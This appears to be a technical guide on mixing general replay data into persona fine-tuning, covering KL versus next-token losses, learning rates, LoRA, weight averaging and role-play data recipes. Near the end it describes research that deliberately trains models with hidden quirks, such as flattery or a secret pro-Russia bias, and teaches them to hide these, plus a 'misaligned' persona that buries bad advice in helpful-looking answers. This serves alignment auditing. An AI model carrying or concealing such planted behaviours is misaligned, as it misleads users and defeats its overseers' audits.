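Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend searching over shares of 5%, 10% and 15% and training lengths of 100 million tokens or more. For the mechanic, 100 million tokens would mean over 300 passes over the replies, so the team needs a smaller plan. Thinking Machines, an AI company, ran a sweep of this kind over the share of chat data. Four widely spaced shares are enough for a start:

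| General share of reply tokens | General replies per pass | Share of examples | Weight relative to target loss | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1× |
| 5% | 46 | 2% | 0.05 | 1.05× |
| 20% | 221 | 10% | 0.25 | 1.25× |
| 50% | 882 | 31% | 1 | 2× |

The weights are for a program that averages over tokens. Each weight is four or five times the one before, because the noise between training runs would hide the effect of smaller steps, such as from 10% to 12%.

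1. Keep the number of passes over the mechanic's conversations the same in every run. A run with a fixed number of steps would show the model fewer of his replies as the general share rose, and the team couldn't tell whether a weak persona came from the general data or from too little practice. As Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, point out, a replay share of ρ then takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. This gives the last column of the table.

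2. Make the smaller general sets part of the larger ones, with the same proportions of French, Python and other abilities. The runs then differ in how much general data they contain and not in what kind. With 46 replies, each of five abilities gets only about nine, so a poor result at 5% may reflect thin coverage.

3. Run the four shares at the planned learning rate and again at a third of it. The eight runs cost about as much as 11 runs without general data. If the lower rate removes most of the forgetting at 0% and the model still learns the persona, the team may need very little replay.

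4. Score every run on the full panel at several checkpoints, including written answers, answer length, over-refusal and the persona on unfamiliar topics. Compare runs at the checkpoint where the persona is strongest on held-out prompts, as Bethune and colleagues did with their target loss.

5. Repeat the most promising setting and the matching 0% run with two more seeds each. A team that can afford only six runs in total should skip most of the sweep and run 0% and 20% three times each. The 20% is a guess that sits above the range Spiegelhalter and colleagues found sufficient and below the point where general text outweighs the target.

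### When to stop adding

Before it sees any results, the team should write down the largest drop it will accept in each general ability and the lowest persona score it will accept. It should then use the smallest share of general data that meets all of these limits. A larger share may improve general test scores slightly, but it makes training longer and may weaken the persona.

A mix passes only if the whole 95% interval for its loss is below the limit, because the true loss may be larger than the measured loss. Suppose the limit for Python is 4 points and the standard error, including variation between runs, is 1.5 points. The interval then extends 2.9 points above the measured loss, so a measured loss of 1 point passes and one of 2 points doesn't. If the mix with 0% general data passes on every ability, the team doesn't need to add any.

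If no share passes, the next step depends on which limit fails. If a single ability keeps failing while the others recover, the team should add examples of that ability and keep the total share the same. If every ability still falls short at 50%, or improves by less than the noise between 20% and 50%, more of the same data is unlikely to help, but a lower learning rate or a KL penalty might. In the LoRA experiments of *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replay alone reduced forgetting about threefold. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 made the reduction more than sevenfold, and the model learned the target task as well as in ordinary fine-tuning. A coefficient of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned the target task less well.

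The hardest case is when the persona drops below its limit before the general abilities have recovered. *EVE* (2026) reports a similar conflict in adapting Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, to earth science. More domain data improved the domain scores but hurt tool use and structured reasoning, and different mixtures gave different trade-offs. The final model averaged the weights of ten runs instead of relying on a single mixture. The mechanic team could average the runs from its sweep without further training, but it would have to score the resulting model from scratch, because averaging runs with strong and weak personas may not produce a model that still sounds like the mechanic.

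## Setting up the training run

Once the mechanic team has its general replies and a few shares to try, it has to decide how to use them in training. Marek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They compared two losses for general data and varied the learning rate and model size. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, and none learned a persona, so their reasoning is more likely to carry over to the mechanic than their settings.

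### One training step

The step below takes 16 of the mechanic's conversations and 4 general ones, the four-to-one ratio that Marek and colleagues used by default. It uses KL divergence as the loss on the general data.

```
T = next 16 target conversations
G = next 4 general conversations

new_T = current model's next-token probabilities on T
target_loss = average over reply tokens in T of
              -log(new_T[actual next token])

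old_G = initial model's next-token probabilities on G (no gradient)
new_G = current model's next-token probabilities on G
general_loss = average over reply tokens in G of
               KL(old_G, new_G)

loss = target_loss + λ × general_loss
compute the gradient of loss for the trainable weights
let the optimizer update those weights
```

To use the ordinary next-token loss on the general data, the team would drop the line for `old_G` and average `-log(new_G[actual next token])` instead.

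Both averages cover reply tokens only. The program selects these tokens with a mask, a list that holds 1 for each token of the reply and 0 for the system prompt, the user's text and any padding. It multiplies each token's loss by its mask value, adds the results and divides by the number of ones. For raw web text, the mask is 1 throughout.

Because each batch has its own average, the strength of the penalty doesn't depend on the length of the replies. A λ of 0.25, which worked in Shi and colleagues' experiments on facts, is a reasonable first value. One pass over the mechanic's conversations takes 125 steps and uses 500 general replies.

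In the KL version, the general loss should be almost exactly zero at the first step, because the current and initial models are still identical. If it isn't, the program is probably giving the two models different inputs.

### Mixing, alternating or repairing afterwards

The team could also put both kinds of data in a single batch with one next-token loss, or alternate between a target batch and a general one. Alternating is nearly equivalent to adding the two losses when the steps are small. With learning rate η, weights w, and gradients g for the target data and h for the general data, plain gradient descent gives

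added together: w − η × [g(w) + λ × h(w)]

alternating: w − η × g(w) − η × λ × h(w − η × g(w))

Alternating target and general batches differs from mixing both in each batch only in that it computes the general gradient after the target step has changed the weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, reduces the difference further because at its common setting it averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps. Long blocks are riskier because the model can drift during a hundred target steps in a row before any general data corrects it.

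In its LoRA baseline with replay, *UniMem* (2026) replaces 10% of the current examples with older ones and avoids such blocks by spacing the older ones evenly. With 1,000 examples, an old one appears about every nine steps. The spacing is worth copying, but the team has only 2,000 conversations, so it should add general replies without removing any conversations.

The team could instead train on the mechanic's conversations alone and run a general stage afterwards, which would let them change the general data without repeating the persona training. But the persona is then the earlier ability, and nothing in the general stage keeps the model from forgetting it. Dong and colleagues' models lost mathematical ability in this way after further training on chat. A persona might be more or less durable than mathematical ability.

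A very short repair stage can work when the model still has an ability but has stopped showing it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, training on ten refusals restored the safety score of a model that had learned to be absolutely obedient. But for harmful requests, it also undid the obedience taught by the fine-tuning. If the mechanic team needs a repair stage, it should mix the mechanic's conversations into the repair data.

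### Why two losses can agree on average and still behave differently

When the initial model wrote the general text, the next-token loss and the KL loss have the same gradient on average. KL divergence can be written as

KL(old, new) = average over the old model's text of [log old probability − log new probability]

Training doesn't change the old probability, so the first term has no effect on the gradient. The second term is the next-token loss on text that the old model wrote. Next-token training on that text therefore approximates training on the KL loss, using only the one token sampled at each position.

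In the earlier example, the initial model answers "yes" with probability 0.8. Suppose persona training has pushed this down to 0.5. The KL gradient on the raw score for "yes" is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the update raises the score. The next-token gradient depends on the sampled answer. It is −0.5 if the text contains "yes" and +0.5 if it contains "no", and the average is

0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3

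The next-token gradient is correct on average, but its standard deviation is 0.4, which is larger than the correction itself, so one update in five goes the wrong way. The standard deviation is still 0.4 before the model has drifted, when the KL gradient is exactly zero.

More general tokens per step average out this noise, which may explain why the advantage of KL differs between experiments. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With their default general batch of about 16,000 tokens, next-token training caused only slightly more forgetting than KL. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, which used about 10,000 general tokens per step, chance could explain the difference between the two losses. The mechanic team's four general replies per step hold only about 1,360 tokens, so the team has a stronger reason to use KL or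 add more general replies.

### When the general text comes from somewhere else

The two losses have different effects on text that the initial model didn't generate, because only next-token training then makes the model more likely to produce that text.

Marek and colleagues tested the difference on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, each with a written description as the prompt. Meta hasn't published Llama's pretraining data, so they substituted either pretraining text from OLMo 3, a fully open model, or text that Llama generated when given only its beginning-of-text marker. The generated text included the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on three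 multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

Fine-tuning on Verilog alone lowered these scores. With either kind of general text, a KL loss almost eliminated the decline. Next-token training on Llama's own text worked less well, which Marek and colleagues attribute to a small batch and noisier gradients. Next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than using no general data, probably because the model was learning a second new body of text alongside the Verilog.

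The experiment covers one small model and didn't measure forgetting in written answers, but it still gives a team that has to use someone else's data a good reason to choose KL. If the data is the model's own answers, next-token training is a reasonable fallback when the extra pass through the initial model takes too much compute.

*GeRe* (2025) also supports adding a loss that compares the two models. It fine-tuned all of a model's weights on 15 tasks in succession. Mixing in general samples improved MMLU by 12% over training without them, and adding a KL loss improved the results further. Matching the models' internal features worked better still and used similar compute, but it requires more changes to the training program than KL.

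### The learning rate changes how much replay has to do

The clearest learning-rate comparison in Marek and colleagues' study uses models with only 6 million parameters. They trained all the models to the same loss on English, then to the same loss on Spanish. Since every model learned the same amount of Spanish, one that was worse at English afterward had forgotten more.

A lower fine-tuning rate caused less forgetting, both with and without a KL loss on general data. The benefit leveled off, however, while the cost kept rising. At low rates, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was constant, so halving the rate doubled the length of training. (A high rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting, but the mechanic team can't change that.)

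Three passes take 375 steps, and at a third of the learning rate the model might need 1,125 steps to learn the persona equally well. If both runs in the team's sweep stop after three passes, the slower one may have forgotten less only because it learned less. The team should compare the runs at the same persona score, and let the slower run continue if it hasn't reached that score.

Replay makes a high learning rate safer. Marek and colleagues mixed English and Spanish text in each batch, trained with a single next-token loss, and measured training time. With replay, the models could train at a high learning rate without the forgetting it otherwise causes, and they reached the target Spanish loss much sooner. For a team that pays for computing by the hour, the shorter training time can offset some of the cost of processing the general data.

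### When a model has no room left

No loss design can prevent all forgetting, because a network can store only a limited amount of information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A small model trained on an enormous amount of text may be close to this limit, in which case it must overwrite something to learn anything new.

One experiment compared a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with one trained on 17,000. Both then learned Spanish with a KL loss on their own text. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one got worse at English as its Spanish improved.

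With a low replay weight, every model reached the target Spanish loss, but forgetting was severe. Raising the weight helped small or heavily trained models preserve more English, but they hadn't learned enough Spanish after 100 passes. When Marek and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, larger models forgot less, though replay made a bigger difference than size.

Model capacity is unlikely to be the team's main obstacle. A one-billion-parameter Llama model learned Verilog with very little forgetting, and a whole language is far more to learn than a mechanic's voice. The team should suspect a lack of capacity only if every replay weight forces a trade-off between the persona and other abilities, and a lower learning rate doesn't help. In that case, starting with a larger model is a better remedy than adding more general data.

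### What LoRA changes

LoRA makes the KL loss easier to use because switching the adapter off gives the initial model's predictions. Full fine-tuning needs a second copy of the model in memory to compute them.

LoRA also introduces the rank r, which affects both learning and forgetting. In the code experiment of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, LoRA scored 0.358 on Python problems at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64 after four passes of training. At rank 256 it reached 0.498, about the same as full fine-tuning's best score of 0.497, and the model still forgot less than with full fine-tuning. Models trained at lower ranks forgot even less but also learned less, so a low rank partly protects a model by limiting what it can learn.

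Marek and colleagues found the contrary result, that LoRA learned less and forgot more, in an experiment on mathematical text. This disagrees with Biderman and colleagues' findings less than the headline results suggest, because they had also found little advantage for LoRA on this kind of data. After long training on mathematical web pages, their LoRA and full fine-tuning runs had nearly the same general scores, 0.616 and 0.613, but full fine-tuning's best GSM8K score was 0.293 and LoRA's was 0.203.

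The two studies also chose learning rates differently. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method, while Marek and colleagues used the same small rate for all of them, which could have put LoRA at a disadvantage. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* recommends setting s, the scale that multiplies the adapter, to 2, especially at high ranks.

Results from a more recent test on a much larger model agree with those of Marek and colleagues. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on documents other models wrote from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, and full fine-tuning with 50% English web text mixed in. The general score averages five tests, mostly in Portuguese.

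| Documents written by | Method | Clinical questions | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Initial model | 27.9 | 68.8 |
| One model | Full fine-tuning | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| One model | LoRA | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One model | Full, with web text | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Four models | Full fine-tuning | 86.3 | 64.1 |
| Four models | LoRA | 77.1 | 61.1 |
| Four models | Full, with web text | 80.0 | 64.3 |

LoRA did worse on both measures, although the paper describes no search for LoRA's best learning rate. The web text helped very little, and with the larger training set it lowered the score on the clinical questions by six points. This isn't surprising, since the text was in English and came from a substitute source, while most of the tests are in Portuguese.

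Smaller models and other tasks can give the opposite result. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small text-classification model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% versus 59.5%), because LoRA's lower forgetting didn't make up for learning the tasks less well.

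For the mechanic, the most relevant comparison may be a side experiment in which Biderman and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of instructions and conversations. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, even at lower ranks. LoRA is a sensible choice for a persona, but the team still needs a run with replay to see whether the adapter alone protects enough against forgetting.

### LoRA with replay

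*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested that combination on Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned one of five writing tasks from only 1,000 examples. One task, replying to a speaker with a stated emotion, is closer to the mechanic's conversations than clinical guidelines are. The models also trained on general data from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, using the next-token loss.

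The researchers computed their KL penalty on the target examples rather than the general text, and they reversed the order of the two models that Marek and colleagues had used. The table averages the results over the four model sizes. Forgetting is the loss in points on six general tests, and target gain is how much more closely answers matched the references.

| Web documents per target example | KL weight | Forgetting | Target gain |
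|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Among the runs with a target gain between 2.4 and 2.7, which learned roughly the same amount, replay alone reduced forgetting more than the weaker KL penalty alone. The stronger penalty removed most forgetting even without general data, but the models learned over a quarter less. OpenAI had also encountered this conflict between learning and preventing forgetting with InstructGPT.

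Adding more web text reduced forgetting only slightly further. Without KL, forgetting was 5.4 points with one document per example and 4.9 with seven, while compute grew about fourfold.

Next-token training on substitute web text helped here but did harm in the Verilog experiment, possibly because a model has much less time to learn the web text when fine-tuned on 1,000 examples than on 200,000. The models and training methods also differed, so a team that uses substitute text should compare the results with those of a run that has no general data.

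The researchers also tried text that the models wrote themselves, but couldn't make it varied enough to make a meaningful difference. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from 9,600 varied prompts. If self-generated replay gives a poor result, the mechanic team should check its general replies for near-duplicates before blaming the method.

The largest models forgot the most. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points, compared with 9.3 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This seems to contradict the idea that larger models have more room to learn without forgetting, but the learning rate may have been too high for the largest model. The researchers chose it from trial runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size.

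### Averaging the weights

Some safeguards work without a general batch, and the team can use them in place of replay or together with it.

| Safeguard | What the team needs | How it combines with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with the initial model | Both sets of weights | Average after a run with replay |
| A penalty on changes to important weights | General data to estimate which weights matter | Add both terms to the loss |
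| Fresh target answers from the current model | A reliable way to score them | Add general replies to each round |
| Target data during pretraining | Control of pretraining | Use replay in the later stages |

Averaging is the easiest to try. For some number a between 0 and 1, each weight of the new model is

(1 − a) × initial weight + a × fine-tuned weight

With LoRA, the fine-tuned weight is W₀ + sBA, so averaging it with the original weight W₀ gives W₀ + a × sBA, where a is the fine-tuned weight's share of the average. The team only has to multiply the adapter by a, so it can test the mechanic at 50%, 70% and 90% strength without any further training.

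The best evidence on behavior comes from Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to be helpful and harmless, and its translation and reading comprehension got worse as its reward rose. They compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, and penalties on changes to the weights or outputs. All of these methods reduced forgetting but also lowered reward somewhat. At the same reward, averaging preserved more ability than almost any other method.

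OpenLLaMA's pretraining data are public, so Lin and colleagues could also try replay. Even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suggest the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining data, about 0.01%. But Bethune and colleagues prevented most forgetting with tiny samples of pretraining text, so low coverage can't be the whole explanation. The comparison also doesn't include the initial model's own answers, which are usually the better general data for a chat model.

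Averaging doesn't always preserve the target behavior. In *LM-Cocktail*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on nine tasks and averaged each fine-tuned model equally with the initial model. Fine-tuning clearly lowered the scores on other tasks in three cases.

| Target task | Measured on | Initial | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Target task | 40.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
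| News topics | 29 other tasks | 46.8 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Paraphrases | Target task | 31.9 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Paraphrases | 29 other tasks | 47.1 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
| Sentiment | Target task | 63.3 | 95.5 | 96.6 |
| Sentiment | 29 other tasks | 46.0 | 38.9 | 41.6 |

Averaging recovered all of the loss for news topics without lowering the target-task score, but for paraphrases it recovered less than a third of the loss and lowered that score by 12 points. A model can choose the right label with less confidence and still get full marks, but a mechanic persona at half strength may sound noticeably less like a mechanic. The team should therefore score the persona at every strength it tries.

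*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tested the penalty on changes to important weights. It used general data to estimate which changes would do the most damage, much as the Hessian does in the formula for the rise in pretraining loss, and penalized those changes during LoRA training. This reduced forgetting by about four points. A stronger penalty slowed or reduced learning, and more varied general data gave better protection. A team with such data can usually replay it directly, which is simpler.

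### Letting the model write the target answers

A team can also change the target data. In one form of self-distillation, the initial model writes answers that show the target behavior, and the team then trains it on those answers. The mechanic team could ask its model to reply as a blunt mechanic and keep the replies that a judge accepts. This data would be closer to what the model already writes.

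*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that training only on answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting. Reinforcement learning caused much less, which the paper attributes mainly to on-policy data, meaning the current model's own answers. *RL's Razor* had also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the difference in terms of KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the training answers, including ones the model would hardly ever write, while reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers.

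The team may not need full reinforcement learning to reduce forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* found that generating new answers at the start of each pass could be enough. For the mechanic, this means collecting replies from the current model, having a judge select the good ones, training on them, and repeating with the updated model.

Relying on this alone is risky. Lin and colleagues' main method was a similar loop, in which the model wrote several answers, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those before writing more. Translation and reading comprehension still declined. The results also depend on the judge. If it rewards rudeness, the mechanic will gradually become ruder than the one in the 2,000 conversations. Adding general replies to each round is straightforward and gives the model practice outside the persona.

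### Introducing the target data during pretraining

A developer that controls pretraining can also mix in target data at that stage. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: pretraining on web text, training on a target such as music or instruction following, and fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the target data into the pretraining text.

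Including music data in pretraining hardly changed how well the 135-million-parameter models performed on it right after the second stage. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models pretrained with music data retained more of it. This held even when each piece of music data appeared exactly once in every model's training, and dividing the data between the first two stages gave the best retention.

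Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear network. If target data appear during pretraining, the network develops separate features for them. Later training doesn't change these features because the new data don't involve them. Without early exposure, the network learns the target by changing features that other tasks share, and later training overwrites those changes.

The mechanic team can't repeat its model's pretraining, and early exposure mainly protects the target behavior from later training. That protection matters if the team plans another round of fine-tuning, for example to teach the mechanic about new car models. Feng and colleagues found that mixing 1% general text into the second stage also helped the small models retain the target behavior through the third stage. The effect was weaker at 1 billion parameters, although replay still protected general ability.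 In a later round, the persona would also be at risk of being forgotten, so the team should include some of the original 2,000 conversations in the replay data.

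## Adding general conversations to a persona dataset

General replies in a persona dataset protect the model's other abilities, but they also teach it when to use the persona. For example, if a model is being trained to talk like a mechanic, a polite, neutral answer to a request for a soup recipe helps preserve its cooking knowledge but also trains it to drop the persona when asked about cooking.

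Suppose 400 of the mechanic's conversations and 100 neutral replies give everyday advice, and the prompts give no clue to which group they belong to. The next-token loss is lowest when the model opens such a reply in the mechanic's voice 80% of the time, so one user in five would get the ordinary assistant. Now suppose all the neutral replies are about Python, which the mechanic's conversations never mention. The model can then use the topic as a cue and drop the voice whenever code comes up, which may or may not be what the team wants.

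The team therefore has to decide whether the mechanic should always be present or appear only on request. There are three ways to write the general replies:

| General replies | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the persona's voice | A persona that is always present | The persona's faults get into the answers |
| Neutral, under a different system prompt | A persona that the developer switches on | The persona depends on the prompt |
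| Neutral, in a small share, with no marker | A persona that should fade for some tasks | The voice becomes unreliable |

(A system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before the conversation.)

### Role-play training doesn't always cause forgetting

The need for general data varies. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes game characters built by Kuaishou GameMind Lab. The developers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3 models on dialogues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters, then used reinforcement learning to correct length, format and repetition. The models got worse at general tasks such as calling tools. To fix this, the developers went back to the original model and trained it to imitate the role-play model. The original model wrote replies, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the role-play model.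 They report that this transferred the characters and recovered the general abilities.

They had also tried LoRA, which easily learned the dialogue format and how to follow a character profile but learned little about the game's world. The mechanic's voice is closer to what LoRA learned well, but LoRA may be a worse fit if the team also wants to teach facts about particular cars.

*RoleCDE* (2026), which trained models to make decisions as a given character would, found much less damage. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four general tests mostly changed only slightly, although Llama's dropped moderately on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The mechanic team therefore can't assume that training its persona will do serious damage, which is another reason to include a run with no general data.

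### Answering general tasks in the persona's voice

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) taught three small chat models 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a remorseful one. They described each persona in about ten first-person statements and put these in the system prompt of another model, GLM 4.5 Air. GLM then answered, in character, general prompts from LIMA, a public instruction set, and new prompts written to bring out the persona. Before training, each chat model answered the same prompts without the statements.

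The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer, here GLM's in-character one, more likely relative to the rejected one. They left the system prompt out of the training data so the model learned to use the voice without being told to. They also added a KL penalty for stability.

The rejected answers were the initial model's own neutral answers, the same kind that Shi and colleagues used for replay. When a persona should always be present, replaying such answers works against it.

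In a second stage, each model generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on this text. Maiya and colleagues then tested three of the personas on general benchmarks, and the table shows some of the results. The "flourishing" persona is candid and puts humanity's well-being first, while the "misaligned" persona hides bad advice in answers that look helpful.

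| Model | Persona | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Initial model | 45.9 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flourishing | 42.9 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Loving | 45.4 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misaligned | 34.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Initial model | 54.7 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flourishing | 47.9 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Loving | 47.4 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
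| Qwen 2.5 7B | Misaligned | 35.6 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. This is mostly right, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points with both benign personas, and the standard error of each score is only 1.2. None of their five benchmarks requires a written answer, and they acknowledge that they didn't test programming.

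Their comparisons also don't show whether the LIMA prompts prevented any forgetting, because both trained versions, the full method and the first stage alone, include those prompts. The other comparisons are with system prompts and with direct changes to the model's internal activations. The researchers suggest that LoRA may explain some of the small changes.

The main danger of this design is that the fine-tuned model learns the content of the persona's general answers along with the voice. The misaligned persona's description encouraged subtly wrong advice, so many of its training answers to LIMA questions were subtly wrong, and Llama's MMLU score fell by more than 13 points. Similarly, if the model playing the mechanic skips steps in a calculation because mechanics are terse, the fine-tuned model will learn to skip them too.

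The mechanic team can replace GLM with the initial model, using self-distillation for the general tasks as well as the target data, and remove the mechanic instruction before training. A KL loss can work the same way if the initial model's prompt includes the mechanic instruction and the trained model's prompt doesn't. This combines two published methods, but the experiments described here didn't test them together, so the combination needs a trial run.

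### Using the system prompt as a marker

If a persona should appear only on request, neutral replies are not counterexamples, provided the model can tell which kind of reply to give. *CoSER* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to play characters from well-known novels. Each role-play example starts with an instruction that describes the scene and the character, and the loss covers only that character's lines. *CoSER* also added Tulu 3, a public instruction set, to maintain general abilities. The model can therefore use the role-play instruction to distinguish when to play a character from when to reply as the ordinary assistant.

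On *CoSER*'s role-play test, the average score rose from 53.0 to 56.5 for the smaller model and from 55.5 to 59.1 for the larger one. The lower scores are from the original Llama models, so the gains show that the role-play training worked but not how much Tulu 3 contributed.

The developers varied the wording of the instructions and sometimes left out details such as the character's motives. The mechanic team should do the same if it uses a marker. A model trained on only one instruction may learn to respond only to that exact wording, and the persona could weaken when a developer rephrases it.

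The instruction should also match the reply. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes a filter that removes details from a character's profile if no reply in the dialogue reflects them. Without the filter, the model practices ignoring parts of its instructions. A model trained on filtered profiles stayed in character better than one trained without the filter. If the mechanic's system prompt mentions a hatred of electric cars, the team should make sure the conversations under it show that hatred, or delete the line.

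A marker such as a system prompt can also keep unusual training data from affecting ordinary conversations. Maiya and colleagues normally left the system prompt out, but they kept one for the models' conversations with themselves. It said that the user was another copy of the same system, which explained the strange exchange in a way that wouldn't apply to ordinary users.

Other role-play projects mix in general data. *RoleMRC* (2025) adds general instructions and outside role-play data because training on a fixed format may cause forgetting. *PsyMem* (2025) trains basic role-play first, then adds general role-based data in a second stage that also teaches the model to use a character's memories.

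*BEYOND DIALOGUE* (2024) started with one part role-play to nine parts casual chat, following earlier work. It then replaced five parts of the chat with exercises on matching dialogue to a character's profile, because each role-play dialogue yielded five such exercises. The final 1:5:4 ratio of role-play, exercises and chat came from precedent and the number of exercises the data pipeline produced, so it is a poor guide to how much chat a persona needs.

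### Neutral answers with no marker

Neutral answers need no marker when the request alone determines which behavior is appropriate. The clearest case is teaching a model a new name. The new identity is relevant when a user asks who made the model but not when they ask about a capital city, so the two sets of answers rarely conflict.

ms-swift, ModelScope's fine-tuning toolkit, has a recipe for this. In ms-swift's *Best Practices for Self-Cognition Fine-Tuning*, the developers mix 500 examples about the model's identity with 500 Chinese and 500 English examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set. They train Qwen2-7B-Instruct with LoRA for one pass, which took about seven minutes. The model then gives its name as Xiao Huang and its developer as ModelScope, and it still knows that Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang.

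The only evidence that the model retained its abilities is its answers to five sample questions before and after training, and there was no run without Alpaca for comparison. The model's style may also have changed. When asked what is delicious "here", the initial model listed ten dishes and cuisines with descriptions, while the fine-tuned model named three dishes in two sentences. This difference could be due to chance, but training on answers from another source could also cause it.

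ms-swift's *Quick Start* still uses the same amounts of Alpaca data with the more recent Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and Qwen's *ms swift* guide uses 600 identity examples and 2,000 general ones. For reasoning models, ms-swift's *Qwen3 Best Practices* suggests having Qwen3 answer Alpaca prompts itself and mixing those answers into datasets that contain no reasoning, to limit the loss of reasoning ability. This change fits the evidence on self-generated replay.

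The mechanic team shouldn't copy these proportions. A persona's identity affects its answers to only a few kinds of questions, so making two thirds of the set neutral answers does little to weaken it. But a voice affects every reply, and the same share of neutral answers could teach the model to use the mechanic's voice only occasionally.

### Models trained to have a quirk

To practice alignment auditing, the search for hidden behaviors in a model, researchers need models with known quirks. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, getting peppier as a conversation goes on, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

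For half of the models, the training set was 6,000 conversations. A version of Claude with a system prompt describing the quirk wrote the assistant's side of every conversation. Half of the conversations used scenarios designed around the quirk, including borderline ones where it shouldn't appear. The other half began with ordinary prompts from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, to keep behavior normal on most inputs.

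Because the same prompted model wrote both halves of the dataset, the researchers didn't have to choose between neutral and in-character general answers. The prompt told Claude to show the quirk "in the relevant context", so a model that always flatters should also flatter in the UltraChat half, while one with a secret political loyalty should answer a cooking question normally. This approach suits the mechanic persona, as long as the team can describe precisely when he should be in character.

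The borderline scenarios are also worth copying. In a formal letter to an insurer about a damaged gearbox, for example, the subject suggests the mechanic persona but the task calls for a neutral voice. Without such cases, the model might learn to adopt the persona whenever cars come up.

The trained models showed their behaviors more strongly than the untrained Llama, but Sheshadri and colleagues measured this in scenarios where the behavior should appear, so the result doesn't show how often it appeared elsewhere. They checked general ability in three models, which kept an average of 95.4% of the initial model's performance on four instruction-following tests. Those three had learned their quirks from documents about the behavior, not from the mixed conversations, so the check is weak evidence about training on a mix that is half general conversations. The experiments varied how a model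 learned its quirk and how it learned to hide it, but kept the general half of the mix fixed.

The project also found that in one of the later training stages, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The affected models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's next message. The worst model did this in 66.3% of responses in a targeted test, and retraining on corrected data reduced the rate to 0.6%. Any team building conversations could make this error, so the mechanic team should check the speaker labels before it trains.

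The table compares the recipes' proportions, with the general share counted in examples. For *BEYOND DIALOGUE*, it counts only the casual chat.

| Recipe | Target behavior | General share | What tells the model which behavior to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Quirk | 50% | The situation described in the quirk |
| ms-swift | Name and developer | 67% | The question |
| Qwen | Name and developer | 77% | The question |
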